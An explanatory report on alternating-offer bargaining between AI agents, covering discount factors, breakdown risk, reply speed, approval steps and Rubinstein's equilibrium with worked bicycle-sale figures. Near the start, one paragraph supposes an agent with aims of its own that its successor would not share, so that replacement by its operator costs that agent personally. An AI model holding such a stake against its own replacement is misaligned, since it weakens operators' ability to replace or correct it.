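# Time pressure and impatience in alternating-offer bargaining between AI agents

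## The bargaining game and what must be known before solving it

In alternating-offer bargaining, one party proposes how to divide something, the other accepts or rejects the proposal, and whoever rejects proposes next. Economists use this procedure as a model of haggling. It now also fits bargaining between language-model agents, which read and make offers under written instructions. Such bargaining has already happened in *Project Deal*, for which the AI company Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees. Its language model Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The answers went into the instructions for one Claude agent per person, and the agents then haggled with each other over real goods.

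Suppose, in a made-up example, that one such agent is selling a used bicycle for its owner and another wants to buy it for a colleague. The seller's agent can't accept less than 200 dollars, and the buyer's agent can't pay more than 300. Any price in between leaves both people better off than no sale. The surplus, which is the two sides' total gain from agreeing, is 100 dollars, and the price determines only how they split it. At 240 dollars, the seller gains 40 and the buyer gains 60. If the agents never agree, the owner keeps the bicycle, the colleague keeps the money, and neither gains anything, so each side's disagreement payoff is zero.

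The buyer's agent opens with an offer of 220. The seller's agent can accept, which ends the bargaining, or reject the offer and propose another price. An offer and the reply make up one round.

### What waiting costs

Nothing in the game so far pushes either agent to settle. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) cites the economist Cross's remark that if it did not matter when the two sides agreed, it would not matter whether they agreed. Its theory therefore starts from what each side loses by waiting.

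The usual measure of patience is the discount factor δ, the fraction of a payoff's value that remains after one round of delay. A higher δ means more patience. At δ = 0.9, 100 dollars is worth 90 now if it arrives next round, 81 if it arrives in two rounds, and about 35 if it arrives in ten. At δ = 0.4, it is worth 40 after one round of delay and 16 after two. Liang and Xu (2026) use this discounting in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, an experiment in which language models bargain over supply contracts. They score an agent's profit π agreed in round τ as π × δ^(τ − 1).

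Rounds can differ in length, so it often helps to state impatience per unit of time instead, as a discount rate r. Over a delay Δ, the two measures are related by δ = e^(−rΔ). If δ is 0.9 for a one-hour round, r is about 0.105 per hour, and δ for a ten-minute round is about 0.983. The relevant delay here is the reply time, which is how long an agent needs to make its own offer after rejecting one.

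Impatience, a preference for having the money sooner, is only one source of time pressure, and it is more complicated for a delegated agent than for a person. Liang and Xu distinguish economic patience, the discount factor that reflects how much the person or firm behind the agent loses from delay, from strategic patience, the discount factor written into the agent's instructions. This report calls the second "prompted patience". The two can differ because a round between language models takes seconds, while the firm's actual delay depends on human review and approval. A firm that can easily wait a month may deploy an agent whose prompt contains δ = 0.4, and a firm that needs a quick deal may deploy one with a high δ.

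A running cost is a fixed sum per round, such as a computation fee or a day's rent on a warehouse, that stays the same however large the deal. A cost of 5 dollars per round takes a tenth of a 50-dollar gain but half of a 10-dollar gain, whereas a discount factor of 0.9 per round would take a tenth of either.

Talks may also end for good before anyone agrees, because the buyer's budget is withdrawn or a server fails. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) treats this risk as a reason to settle that is separate from a preference for early payoffs. If every refusal carries a one-in-ten chance of ending the talks with nothing for either side, 100 dollars next round are worth 90 on average, even to an agent that does not mind waiting. The breakdown risk λ is the rate of such endings per unit of time. When breakdown leaves an agent with nothing,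 λ adds to the discount rate r, and δ becomes e^(−(r+λ)Δ). *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a bargaining agent that makes a similar adjustment. When it does not know how many rounds remain, it multiplies both sides' discount factors by 0.97, which turns 0.9 into 0.873. A breakdown affects both agents at once, whereas impatience may affect only one of them.

A deadline is a moment after which an agent can no longer agree to a deal. The deadline itself does not reduce the value of a deal made before that moment, but an agent that waits past it loses the deal's entire value, so no constant discount factor δ can represent a deadline.

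The last source, specific to artificial agents, is that an operator may replace the agent during the talks with a newer model or one with different instructions. Whether this creates pressure depends on whose gains count. If the successor carries on with the same mandate, the bicycle's owner loses little. But an agent with an aim of its own that its successor would not share stands to lose the whole value of a late agreement, even if the sale goes through. For that agent, replacement acts like a risk of breakdown that only one side bears.

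### Empty threats and a two-round game

Knowing the costs of delay is not enough to determine the price, because either agent can make threats. Suppose the seller's agent announces that it will refuse anything under 295. If the buyer's agent believes this, it offers 295, and neither agent can then do better by changing its own plan alone. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium. But the threat may not be credible, because if the last offer were 280, the seller's agent would get 80 by accepting and nothing by refusing.

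Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules such threats out. A strategy specifies a move for every situation that could arise, including those the strategy itself would avoid. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by departing at any point in the game, not just at the start. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, prove that backward induction finds these equilibria in a game with a maximum number of moves, which means solving the last move first, then the move before it, and so on to the beginning.

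In a two-round version of the bicycle negotiation, the buyer's agent names a price in round 1. If the seller's agent rejects it, the seller's agent names a price in round 2. If the buyer's agent rejects that price, the talks end and neither agent gets anything. Both discount factors are 0.9, and both agents know all of this.

Start at the end. In round 2 the buyer's agent can have the price on the table or nothing, so it accepts any price up to 300. The seller's agent asks for 300 and takes the whole surplus of 100. (At exactly 300 the buyer's agent has no reason to prefer yes to no. If it said no, the seller's agent could ask a cent less, so the theory lets it accept.)

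In round 1, the seller's agent can refuse and get 100 one round later, which is worth 90 today. It therefore accepts any price of 290 or more, which gives it at least 90, and rejects anything lower. If the buyer's agent offered less, it would end up with nothing in round 2, so it offers 290 and keeps 10. The seller's agent accepts at once and never makes a counteroffer, but its ability to make one determines the price.

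If the seller's discount factor falls to 0.4, waiting is worth only 40 to the seller, so the opening offer drops to 240 and the buyer keeps 60. The change in the seller's patience alone shifts 50 dollars to the buyer. The buyer's discount factor does not affect the result, because the buyer's agent expects nothing from round 2 and so has nothing to discount. The buyer's patience would matter if there were a third round in which the buyer's agent made an offer. The 90 to 10 split is also due in large part to the seller having the last offer, an advantage specific to games of fixed length.

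The analysis assumes that each agent cares only about its own side's money. Osborne and Rubinstein report that about 19,000 students answered a question on how they would divide 100 dollars with another person in a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In theory, the proposer keeps everything, or all but the smallest coin. About half of the students proposed an equal split, and only about 11 percent offered the other person 0 or 1 dollar. The money was imaginary, but the gap between the theory and the answers is large. Osborne and Rubinstein attribute it to the players' preferences, since some people like fairness and others take a low offer as an insult, and do not consider it a refutation of the equilibrium concept. A language model trained on human writing might have picked up either habit, so the assumption should be checked.

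### What to fix before computing anything

The two-round game had a definite answer because its description was complete. The table lists what a complete description must contain, with the bicycle and Liang and Xu's main experiment as examples.

| To fix | Bicycle, two rounds | Liang and Xu |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents divide | A surplus of 100 dollars, through the price | The profit from a wholesale contract, through a quantity and a payment |
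| Disagreement payoffs | Zero for both | Zero for both |
| Order of offers | Buyer's agent first, then alternating | Alternating; the buyer opens in half of the conditions, the seller in the other half |
| Reply times | Equal, one round each | Not in the payoffs, which count rounds and not seconds |
| Cost of delay | δ = 0.9 on both sides | Buyer and seller at 0.9 and 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, or 0.9 and 0.4 |
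| How talks end | Acceptance, or a second rejection | Acceptance, or ten rounds without it |
| Who knows what | Both know everything | Both know everything except the demand for the product, which only the buyer knows |

Some of these entries, such as the units of the offer, can determine whether the theory predicts anything. Binmore and colleagues point out that if the parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and both have the same δ above 0.99, then every division is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The bicycle example has the same structure, with a surplus of 100 and prices in whole dollars. Binmore and colleagues regard the case as a curiosity because people usually perceive small differences in money more finely than small differences in delay. That is less reassuring for agents whose prompts contain a δ of 0.995 and an instruction to quote round prices. The number of parties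 matters too. With three agents taking turns, any division is an equilibrium if δ is at least one half.

"No agreement" also needs to be defined, since Binmore and colleagues distinguish several ways of not agreeing. An agent may walk away and take the best deal available elsewhere, its outside option. An external event may break off the talks. Or the agents may go on rejecting each other's offers forever. An agent can end up with quite different amounts in these cases, and having an outside option does not always improve the deal it gets. Suppose that the bicycle talks have no last round, that both agents have δ = 0.9, and that an agent can walk away only after rejecting an offer. The agent that responds first then gets about 47 of the 100 in equilibrium. If a rival bicycle would give this agent's side a gain of 40, its share stays the same, because it cannot credibly threaten to give up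 a deal worth 47 for one worth 40. If the rival bicycle would give a gain of 60, the agent's share rises to exactly 60.

The possible outcomes also depend on when an agent can leave. If it can leave right after the other side refuses its offer, it can threaten to make every proposal its "final offer". The other side believes the threat in some equilibria but not in others. Binmore and colleagues associate this version with fast deals over the telephone. Software agents that can close a connection at any time seem closer to this version than to two people at a table.

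The condition in the last row of the table is probably the hardest to satisfy in practice. In the bicycle game, each agent knows the other's limit and the other's δ. Liang and Xu likewise give each agent both discount factors, and they leave to future work the case in which an agent must guess the other's patience. Outside an experiment, a seller's agent would seldom know that the buyer can go up to 300, let alone how much the buyer minds a delay.

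### Where the model comes from

The formal theory of bargaining began with the mathematician John Nash in the early 1950s (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990, *Bargaining and markets*). Nash's solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs, without modelling how they reach it. For the bicycle, each side gains 50 (50 × 50 = 2,500, against 40 × 60 = 2,400 at a price of 240). The weighted Nash solution gives each gain an exponent that measures that side's bargaining power. If the buyer's exponent is 2 and the seller's is 1, the buyer gets two thirds of the total gain. The formula does not explain where the exponents come from, but later models with explicit time offered an explanation.

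Binmore and colleagues credit the economist Ingolf Ståhl as the first to investigate alternating offers, in work from 1967 and 1972. Ståhl fixed the number of rounds and reasoned back from the last one, as in the two-round game above. This method requires a last round. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, dropped the fixed end and still obtained a single equilibrium split for agents who discount at constant rates. The agent in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* uses Ståhl's recursion when it knows the number of rounds and Rubinstein's formula when it does not. When deciding whether to accept an offer, it keeps its theoretical threshold between 40 and 70 percent of the pot.

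For talks without a fixed end, the theory predicts that the agents will agree in the first round, and that an agent's share rises with its own patience and falls with the other agent's. In the words of Binmore and colleagues, "it always pays to be more patient". The more patient agent does not always get more than half, because the first proposer also has an advantage, but that advantage fades as both agents become more patient or the rounds become shorter.

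Whether language-model agents bargain as predicted has to be tested. If they don't, they might lack an item in the table, such as the other side's δ, or they might have every item but not reason backwards from it. Liang and Xu designed their prompts with the second possibility in mind. The prompts give the agents the payoff formulas, both discount factors and the round limit, but no advice on what to offer.

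## Working out the split when the agents differ in patience

Backward induction worked for the two-round bicycle negotiation because the second round was the last. If the agents can keep making offers indefinitely, there is no last round to start from. Rubinstein showed that the game still has a definite answer. The reasoning relies on the game repeatedly returning to the same position. After two refusals, the same agent is proposing again, the surplus is still 100 dollars, and both agents discount the future as they did before.

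### Two indifference conditions

Agent 1 bargains for the buyer and agent 2 for the seller, over a surplus normalized to 1. Suppose for now that each agent keeps the same share every time it proposes, x for agent 1 and y for agent 2.

When agent 1 proposes, agent 2 can refuse and get y one round later, which is worth δ2 × y now. Agent 1 has no reason to offer more than that, and if it offers less, agent 2 will refuse. So agent 1 offers exactly that amount:

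1 − x = δ2 × y

The same reasoning applies when agent 2 proposes:

1 − y = δ1 × x

In both cases the responder is indifferent between accepting and refusing. Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − δ2(1 − δ1x), and solving for x gives the share of the agent that proposes first:

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

The bicycle figures from here on are calculated from this formula, not taken from a paper. If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer keeps 0.1/0.19, or 52.6 percent. The buyer's agent offers about 247 dollars and the seller's agent accepts. With the same discount factors, the price in the two-round version was 290 dollars.

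If the seller's discount factor falls to 0.4 while the buyer's stays at 0.9, the buyer's agent keeps 0.6/0.64, or 93.8 percent, of the surplus when it proposes first, and the price is about 206 dollars. When the seller's agent proposes first, it keeps 0.1/0.64, or 15.6 percent, and the buyer gets 84.4 percent. The seller's agent can't do better by refusing the buyer's first offer. It gets 6.25 dollars by accepting. If it refused, it could keep 15.63 dollars as the next proposer, but at a discount factor of 0.4 that is worth 6.25 dollars now.

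### Why no other split survives

The two equations describe one equilibrium, in which each agent makes the same demand every time. They don't show that it is the only one.

*Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) explains that Nash equilibrium alone would allow any split. For example, with δ = 0.9 on both sides, both agents could plan to always propose 70 dollars for the buyer and 30 for the seller, and to refuse anything that gives them less. Neither can gain by changing its plan alone. But if the buyer's agent offered 28, the seller's agent would do better to accept, because refusing would get it 30 a round later, which is worth only 27 now. Its plan to refuse is therefore an empty threat, and subgame perfection rules out this pair of plans.

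Weak bounds on what a proposer can get can be tightened until they rule out everything except 52.6. A proposer can't get more than 100 dollars. An agent that refuses an offer becomes the next proposer, so it can expect at most 100 next round, worth 90 now, and it will accept any offer above 90. A proposer can therefore always secure about 10. The agent that refuses can also secure 10 next round, worth 9 now, so no proposer can get more than 91. Refusing is then worth at most 81.9, so a proposer can secure 18.1, which lowers the upper bound to 83.7. Repeating the argument brings the upper and lower bounds together at 52.6.

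Ray does this in one step for any two discount factors. Let m1 and M1 be the lowest and highest payoffs that agent 1 can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when it proposes first, and m2 and M2 the same for agent 2. Then

m1 ≥ 1 − δ2M2 and M2 ≤ 1 − δ1m1

The first inequality holds because agent 2 accepts anything better than its best possible future, and the second because agent 1 refuses anything worse than its worst possible future. Combining them gives m1 ≥ (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2). The same two inequalities with the agents swapped show that M1 can't exceed this number, so agent 1's worst and best equilibrium payoffs are equal. Agent 2 could also make an offer that it expects agent 1 to refuse, and wait. But waiting brings it at most δ2M2, which is less than M2, so it can't reach its best payoff this way. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues credit this kind of proof to the economists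 Shaked and Sutton.

The proof covers strategies with memory, including ones that reward or punish earlier offers. This matters because the simpler approach, which assumes from the start that the agents always repeat themselves, also restricts what they believe. Binmore and colleagues give the example of a player who should offer an even split in equilibrium but has always demanded 60 percent. Under the assumption, the other player must still expect an even split next time, which Binmore and colleagues find hard to justify as a starting point. The proof reaches the same prediction without the assumption, so an agent gains nothing in this game from having been stubborn in earlier rounds.

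The argument also explains why the agents agree at once. When both agents have δ = 0.9, a deal next round is worth 10 dollars less in total than the same deal today. The proposer can give the responder exactly what refusing would bring and keep those 10 dollars. If the buyer's agent made an unacceptable offer, it would get 47.4 dollars as the responder in the next round. That is worth 42.6 dollars today, less than the 52.6 it would get by agreeing now.

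### Shorter rounds

With equal patience, the first proposer gets about 5 dollars more than the responder only because a refusal costs a whole round. If rounds get shorter, so does this advantage. Writing each discount factor as e^(−rΔ), where r is the discount rate and Δ the reply time, turns the first proposer's share into

(1 − e^(−r2Δ)) / (1 − e^(−(r1 + r2)Δ))

For a small number z, 1 − e^(−z) is nearly equal to z. As Δ shrinks, the top approaches r2Δ and the bottom (r1 + r2)Δ. The Δ cancels, and agent 1's share tends to

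r2 / (r1 + r2)

The same limit applies if agent 2 proposes first. The table shows how quickly the order of offers stops mattering when the discount factors are per hour. Amounts are in dollars out of 100.

| Time per round | Both at 0.9: first proposer / responder | 0.9 against 0.4: patient agent if it proposes first / second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 52.6 / 47.4 | 93.8 / 84.4 |
| 10 minutes | 50.4 / 49.6 | 90.5 / 88.9 |
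| 1 minute | 50.0 / 50.0 | 89.8 / 89.6 |
| Limit | 50 / 50 | 89.7 / 89.7 |

In the limit, both agents lose money at the same speed by holding out. The patient agent has 89.7 dollars at stake and loses it at a rate of about 10.5 percent per hour, or 9.45 dollars. The impatient agent has 10.3 dollars at stake and loses it at a rate of about 92 percent per hour, also 9.45 dollars. The agent that discounts faster must have less at stake for the two losses to be equal.

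The split depends on the ratio of the discount rates, not their absolute size. Suppose the bicycle's buyer discounts at 1 percent a year and the seller at 4 percent. An hour's delay in receiving the full 100 dollars would cost the seller less than a twentieth of a cent, yet the buyer still gets 80 dollars and the seller 20. The split would be the same if the rates were 1 and 4 percent per minute, as long as offers followed each other fast enough.

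Binmore and colleagues discuss the objection to the model that an agent that has just refused an offer would want to make its own at once, rather than wait out the rest of the round. Short rounds also help with this, because the agent doesn't have to wait if the round lasts only as long as the reply takes. But the formula assumes that both agents need the same time to reply. When one is faster, the split no longer depends only on the ratio of the discount rates.

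### Patience as bargaining power

The previous section left the exponents in the weighted Nash solution unexplained, but they can be derived from the alternating-offer model. In the limit of short rounds, agent 1's exponent is 1/r1 and agent 2's is 1/r2, where r1 and r2 are their discount rates. An agent with half the other's discount rate therefore has twice the bargaining power.

This follows from the two indifference conditions. Moving from agent 1's proposal to agent 2's multiplies agent 1's gain by e^(−r1Δ) and agent 2's gain by e^(r2Δ). Raised to the powers 1/r1 and 1/r2, these factors become e^(−Δ) and e^Δ, which cancel, so both proposals give the same weighted product. As agent 1's share goes from 0 to 1, this product rises to a single peak and then falls, so the two proposals lie on opposite sides of the peak. With hourly rounds and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4, the proposals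 give the patient agent 93.8 and 84.4 dollars. Shorter rounds bring the proposals together, and they can only meet at the peak, where agent 1's share is r2/(r1 + r2).

Nash derived his solution from four general principles. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that two of them, efficiency and symmetry, already force an even split when the players value money in the same way. Efficiency means that no other deal would be better for both, and symmetry means that swapping the players' labels changes nothing. The weighted solution gives up symmetry because agents who differ in patience are not interchangeable, and its exponents measure how much they differ.

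Binmore and colleagues (1986) show that alternating-offer bargaining has a single equilibrium whether the pressure to agree comes from impatience or from the risk of breakdown. In both cases, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as that pressure becomes negligible. The source of the pressure affects each agent's weight in that solution, since a shared risk of breakdown pulls the weights towards equality.

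The weights also depend on what the discount factor multiplies. Suppose an agent values a gain of z dollars at the square root of z and discounts that value by 0.9 per round. It ranks all possible deals in the same order as an agent that values z dollars at z and discounts by 0.81, because squaring √z × 0.9^t gives z × 0.81^t. The two agents bargain identically, although one appears to discount at twice the rate of the other. For any two agents, we can choose units of value that give them the same discount factor, and the weighted solution then becomes Nash's original one. Binmore and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the weights. In an agent's instructions, "your discount factor is 0.9" is incomplete unless it also states whether the factor applies to dollars or to some other score.

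### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

**Known preferences.** The first proposer offers the smallest amount that the other agent will accept, so it must know that amount. Offering slightly too little can lose it much more than offering slightly too much. With hourly rounds and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4, the buyer's agent should offer the seller's agent a gain of 6.25 dollars. If it offers 7.25, it loses one dollar. If it offers 6, the seller's agent refuses and makes the next proposal, and the buyer's agent ends up with 84.4 dollars a round later. That is worth 75.9 dollars now, almost 18 dollars less than it would have kept by offering 6.25. Rasmusen describes the general pattern, in which a tougher proposal loses the proposer nothing until it reaches the point where the other side refuses, and there the loss jumps.

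An agent that has to guess the other's patience can't work out exactly the smallest offer the other will accept. It may offer more to be safe, or offer too little and lose a round, so the prediction of immediate agreement also no longer holds.

In Rasmusen's alternative model, each player picks a level of toughness. The tougher a player is, the larger its share but the more likely the talks are to collapse. In his first example, both players choose the same level, the surplus splits evenly, and the talks fail half the time. A player with a larger share would have more to lose from a collapse, which pushes the shares back to equality. Patience plays no part in this result, so an even split doesn't by itself show that two agents are equally patient.

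**Constant discounting.** In the formula, each round of delay reduces a deal's value to an agent by the same fraction. Suppose instead that the seller's discount factor is 0.9 between rounds 1 and 2 but 0.4 for every later round, perhaps because its warehouse rent is about to rise with the amount stored. The buyer's factor stays at 0.9, and the buyer proposes first. If the talks reach round 2, the seller will be in the weak position computed earlier and can keep only 15.6 dollars. That is worth 14.1 dollars in round 1, so the buyer keeps 85.9. With a constant 0.9 on both sides, the buyer would have kept 52.6. The seller's impatience about later rounds therefore costs it about 33 dollars, even though it is as patient as the buyer between rounds 1 and 2.

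The answer in this example is still unique. *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2021) extends Rubinstein's model to any positive discounting, as long as preferences are dynamically consistent. This means that an agent doesn't change its mind about a trade-off between two dates merely because the dates have come closer. The paper also tests a version of the game with human participants. The bargaining itself takes negligible time, but each disagreement postpones payment, and the length of each participant's delay is random. Because chance decides who has to wait longer, the design separates patience from personality. The paper reports causal evidence that patience is a significant source of bargaining power. The timing of the experiment also resembles that of talks between software agents.

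The result is less secure when the agents' time preferences are not dynamically consistent. In *Time Preferences and Bargaining*, Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2018) works out which pairs of time preferences leave only one equilibrium. The equilibrium is still unique under present bias, which makes a delay starting now feel worse than the same delay starting later. But if an agent minds a delay in the near future more than one that starts immediately, the game may have several equilibria, some of which involve delay.

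Rubinstein's general theorem also requires that an agent with a larger share wants more compensation for waiting. Proportional discounting meets this condition, but a fixed loss per round does not and can lead to a much more extreme split.

When the agents were equally patient, an outside option had to be worth almost half the surplus to change the split, but an impatient agent's outside option changes it at a much lower value. Without one, the seller's agent with δ = 0.4 gets 6.25 dollars as the first responder. If a rival buyer would give the seller a gain of 30 dollars, the seller's agent gets exactly 30 dollars, and the buyer's agent keeps 70 dollars instead of 93.75. If both sides could do better elsewhere, they would not reach an agreement.

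According to Binmore and colleagues, the disagreement payoff is what each side gets while the talks drag on, and the outside option only sets a floor. If we instead treated the seller's 30 dollars as its disagreement payoff and split the remaining 70 according to patience, the seller would get about 37 dollars with very short rounds, 7 more than it gets in the game. Binmore and colleagues observe that models of wage negotiations commonly use the outside option in this way. They also find it worrying that Harsanyi and Selten, using a somewhat different bargaining model, came to strikingly different conclusions about outside options.

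What the players do during the talks can also affect the split. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players' payoffs in each round without agreement depend on a separate game between them. For example, two firms might keep trading under an old contract while their agents negotiate a new one, and each firm might be able to make this trade easier or harder for the other. Such a model can have several equilibria, so the two discount factors may no longer be enough to predict the split.

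**Unlimited rounds.** A known last round brings back the advantage of making the last offer. At δ = 0.9 on both sides, the first proposer gets 100 dollars in a one-round game, 10 with two rounds, 91 with three and 18.1 with four. These are the floors and ceilings from the uniqueness argument. The first proposer's share slowly approaches 52.6 dollars as the number of rounds grows. With a limit of ten rounds, as in Liang and Xu's experiment, it would still be only 34.3.

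If the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.4 and the patient agent makes the first offer in a ten-round game, it gets 93.2 dollars, almost the same as the 93.8 it would get with no limit on rounds. The effect of the last offer is multiplied by δ1δ2 for every two rounds added. That factor is 0.36 here, compared with 0.81 when both discount factors are 0.9. Rubinstein's formula is therefore a good approximation for a game of moderate length if at least one agent is quite impatient, but a poor one if both are patient.

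**A finely divisible surplus and a cost of delay.** The argument against the 70–30 split relied on an offer of 28, which was less than 30 but better than waiting for 30. No such offer exists if waiting costs less than the smallest coin, which is why every division was an equilibrium in the previous section's whole-cents example. The same is true for the buyer and seller with yearly rates of 1 and 4 percent if they bargain in whole cents with an hour between offers, so the predicted 80–20 split is only one of many equilibria.

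If neither agent discounts, the indifference conditions don't determine a unique split, even when the surplus is perfectly divisible. With δ1 = δ2 = 1, they become 1 − x = y and 1 − y = x, which are the same equation, and every x between 0 and 1 solves it. The seller's threat to hold out for 30 dollars is now credible, and so is a threat to hold out for 95, because a dollar later is worth a dollar today. The agents also have no reason to agree now rather than in a thousand rounds.

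If only one agent discounts, however slightly, the formula gives the whole surplus to the other. Two agents with discount rates near zero can therefore end up with almost any split, depending on which rate is closer to zero. Language-model agents whose instructions mention no cost of delay may be in this position, unless they are impatient by default.

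## Counting reply speed and running costs

With very short rounds, agent 1's share came to r2/(r1 + r2), assuming both agents take the same time to reply. But software agents often reply at different speeds. One may run on a small model that replies within a second, while the other reasons at length, runs on slower hardware or waits for a person to approve its messages.

### Why a slow agent gets less

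Let Δ1 be agent 1's reply time, from its refusal of an offer to the arrival of its own offer, and let Δ2 be the same for agent 2. The two indifference conditions still hold, but the delay in each is now the responder's reply time. It is Δ2 when agent 1 proposes, because agent 2 can refuse and make its own offer after that delay, and Δ1 when agent 2 proposes.

1 − x = e^(−r2Δ2) × y

1 − y = e^(−r1Δ1) × x

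These are the old equations with δ1 = e^(−r1Δ1) and δ2 = e^(−r2Δ2), so the old solution applies. If both reply times are short, agent 1's share is close to

r2Δ2 / (r1Δ1 + r2Δ2)

whoever proposes first. Doubling an agent's reply time has the same effect as doubling its discount rate. With hourly discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, one agent discounts about 8.7 times as fast as the other, and at equal speed the patient agent gets 89.7 percent. If the patient agent takes 87 seconds over each reply and the impatient one takes 10, the split is even.

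Both sides lose while a slow agent thinks, but the slow agent doesn't gain from this because the fast agent can avoid the wait. The fast agent can offer exactly what refusing would be worth to the slow agent, which will then accept at once. The longer the slow agent would need to make a counteroffer, the less refusing is worth to it and the less the fast agent has to offer. When the slow agent makes the offer, the fast agent loses almost nothing by refusing, because it can make its own offer a moment later. The slow agent therefore has to offer nearly as much as the fast agent would demand.

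### One example in four steps

Suppose the buyer's agent in the bicycle negotiation replies in 1 second and the seller's agent in 10. These reply times are invented, but the shares follow from the formula.

| Step | Reply times, buyer and seller | Discount rates, buyer to seller | Buyer's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Equal discount rates | 1 s and 10 s | 1 to 1 | 10/11, or 91% | 209 dollars |
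| 2. A 60-second approval of every reply | 61 s and 70 s | 1 to 1 | 70/131, or 53% | 247 dollars |
| 3. No approval, each agent discounts by its own computing time | 1 s and 10 s | 10 to 1 | 10/20, or 50% | 250 dollars |
| 4. Both changes | 61 s and 70 s | 10 to 1 | 70/680, or 10% | 290 dollars |

In step 2, the buyer's agent still replies nine seconds faster, but the formula depends on the ratio of the reply times, which has fallen from 10 to about 1.15.

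Step 3 changes what counts as waiting. An agent that runs ten times as fast does ten times as much computing per second. If it loses a fixed fraction of the deal's value per unit of its own computing, it loses ten times as much per second as the slow agent. Its greater speed and its greater impatience per second then cancel out. Speed also has no effect when the discount factor applies to each round however long the round takes, as in Liang and Xu's experiment.

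In step 4, the approval step prevents the buyer's agent from using its speed, but the agent still discounts every second ten times as heavily. This assumes the agent counts the wait for approval as lost computing time. If it ignored that wait, the split would stay even.

When only one side needs approval, the result depends on which messages the rule covers. Suppose the discount rates are equal again and only the buyer's owner has to approve replies. If the rule covers counteroffers but not acceptances, the buyer's agent takes 61 seconds to make a counteroffer and the seller's takes 10, so the buyer's share falls to 10/71, or 14 percent. If the rule covers acceptances too, the buyer's share rises to 70/71, or 99 percent. The seller's agent then takes 10 seconds to make a counteroffer and waits another 60 for the buyer's side to accept, so refusing postpones the deal by 70 seconds. The buyer's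 agent waits 60 seconds for approval whether it accepts or refuses, so refusing postpones the deal by only one second.

The buyer's agent couldn't get this advantage by stalling on purpose. Once it had an acceptable offer, it would do better to accept immediately, so a threat to stall wouldn't be credible. A fixed approval rule removes the option of accepting immediately.

### When a few seconds cost less than a cent

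The formula contains only ratios, so it predicts a 91 to 9 split even when a second of delay costs almost nothing, as is usual at ordinary interest rates. At 5 percent a year, a ten-second delay in receiving 1,000 dollars costs 1,000 × 0.05 × 10/31,536,000 dollars, or less than two thousandths of a cent.

If the agents quote prices in whole cents, a delay that costs them this little brings back the earlier problem that any division can be an equilibrium. Van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989), in *Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit*, calculate how large a sum has to be to avoid this problem. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year and a smallest unit of one cent, every full division of the money is an equilibrium for sums up to 36.50 dollars if a round takes a day. The limit is 876 dollars if a round takes an hour, about 52,600 dollars if it takes a minute, and more than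 3 million dollars if it takes a second. By the same calculation, two agents that discount at 5 percent a year and need at most ten seconds per reply could end up with any division of a surplus up to about 630,000 dollars.

Immediate agreement is no longer certain either. Van Damme and colleagues construct equilibria in which the agents reject each other's offers for any number of rounds and then settle on any division that gives both something. If one agent departs from this plan, both switch to an equilibrium in which that agent gets nothing. The switch is credible because every division, including 100 to 0, is an equilibrium outcome from that point on.

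If the number of rounds is limited, dealing in whole cents has the opposite effect and removes almost all doubt about the outcome. The agent with the last offer can take at least all but one cent in the last round. One round earlier, it refuses anything less because waiting costs it less than a cent, so the other agent can get at most one cent. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The advantage of making the last offer therefore persists however many rounds there are, whereas with perfectly divisible money it fades as the number of rounds grows.

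Van Damme and colleagues call Rubinstein's model "an imbalanced idealization" because it includes one very weak influence, the interest lost during a round, and leaves out another, the smallest coin. They suggest that a model should include both or neither, and they doubt that either would affect how real people bargain. They also prove that the equilibrium payoffs approach Rubinstein's solution if the unit of money shrinks while the length of a round stays the same. Software that can quote fractions of a cent could therefore get close to that solution in principle, but the fractions would have to be tiny. With 1,000 dollars at stake, ten-second replies and interest of 5 percent a year for both sides, their bound guarantees that the possible outcomes span no more than one dollar only if the smallest unit is below about two millionths of a cent.

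Reply speed therefore matters only if delay costs more than lost interest, as it can when the talks might break down. If the talks have a 1 percent chance per minute of ending for good and leaving both sides with nothing, a ten-second delay on 1,000 dollars costs about 1.67 dollars, far more than a cent. This risk λ is added to both discount rates and is much larger than either, so differences in patience almost disappear from the formula, and agent 1's share is close to Δ2/(Δ1 + Δ2). Two agents with yearly rates of 1 and 4 percent would split the surplus about evenly if they replied at the same speed, and about 91 to 9 in favor of the faster one if it replied in a tenth of the other's time. This holds only if the risk grows with time, as it does when a server may fail. If the risk is instead that the other side gives up after a refusal, it is the same for every refusal, however quickly the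 counteroffer follows.

### Fixed costs per round

Computing fees may also exceed interest over such short delays. A fee of a tenth of a cent per reply is about sixty times the interest on 1,000 dollars for ten seconds. Because the fee is fixed rather than proportional to the amount at stake, it completely changes the predicted split.

Suppose neither bicycle agent discounts, but each further round costs the buyer's agent 1 dollar and the seller's agent 5. Assume the seller's agent keeps y dollars whenever it proposes. When the buyer's agent proposes, it then needs to offer only y − 5, and keeps 105 − y. When the seller's agent proposes, it has to offer the buyer's agent 1 dollar less than that, or 104 − y, which leaves the seller's agent with y − 4 rather than the assumed y. Repeating the argument takes another 4 dollars from the seller's agent each time, until its share can't fall any further.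 The buyer's agent therefore gets the whole 100 dollars when it proposes first. When the seller's agent proposes first, it keeps 1 dollar, because the buyer's agent would have to pay that much for another round.

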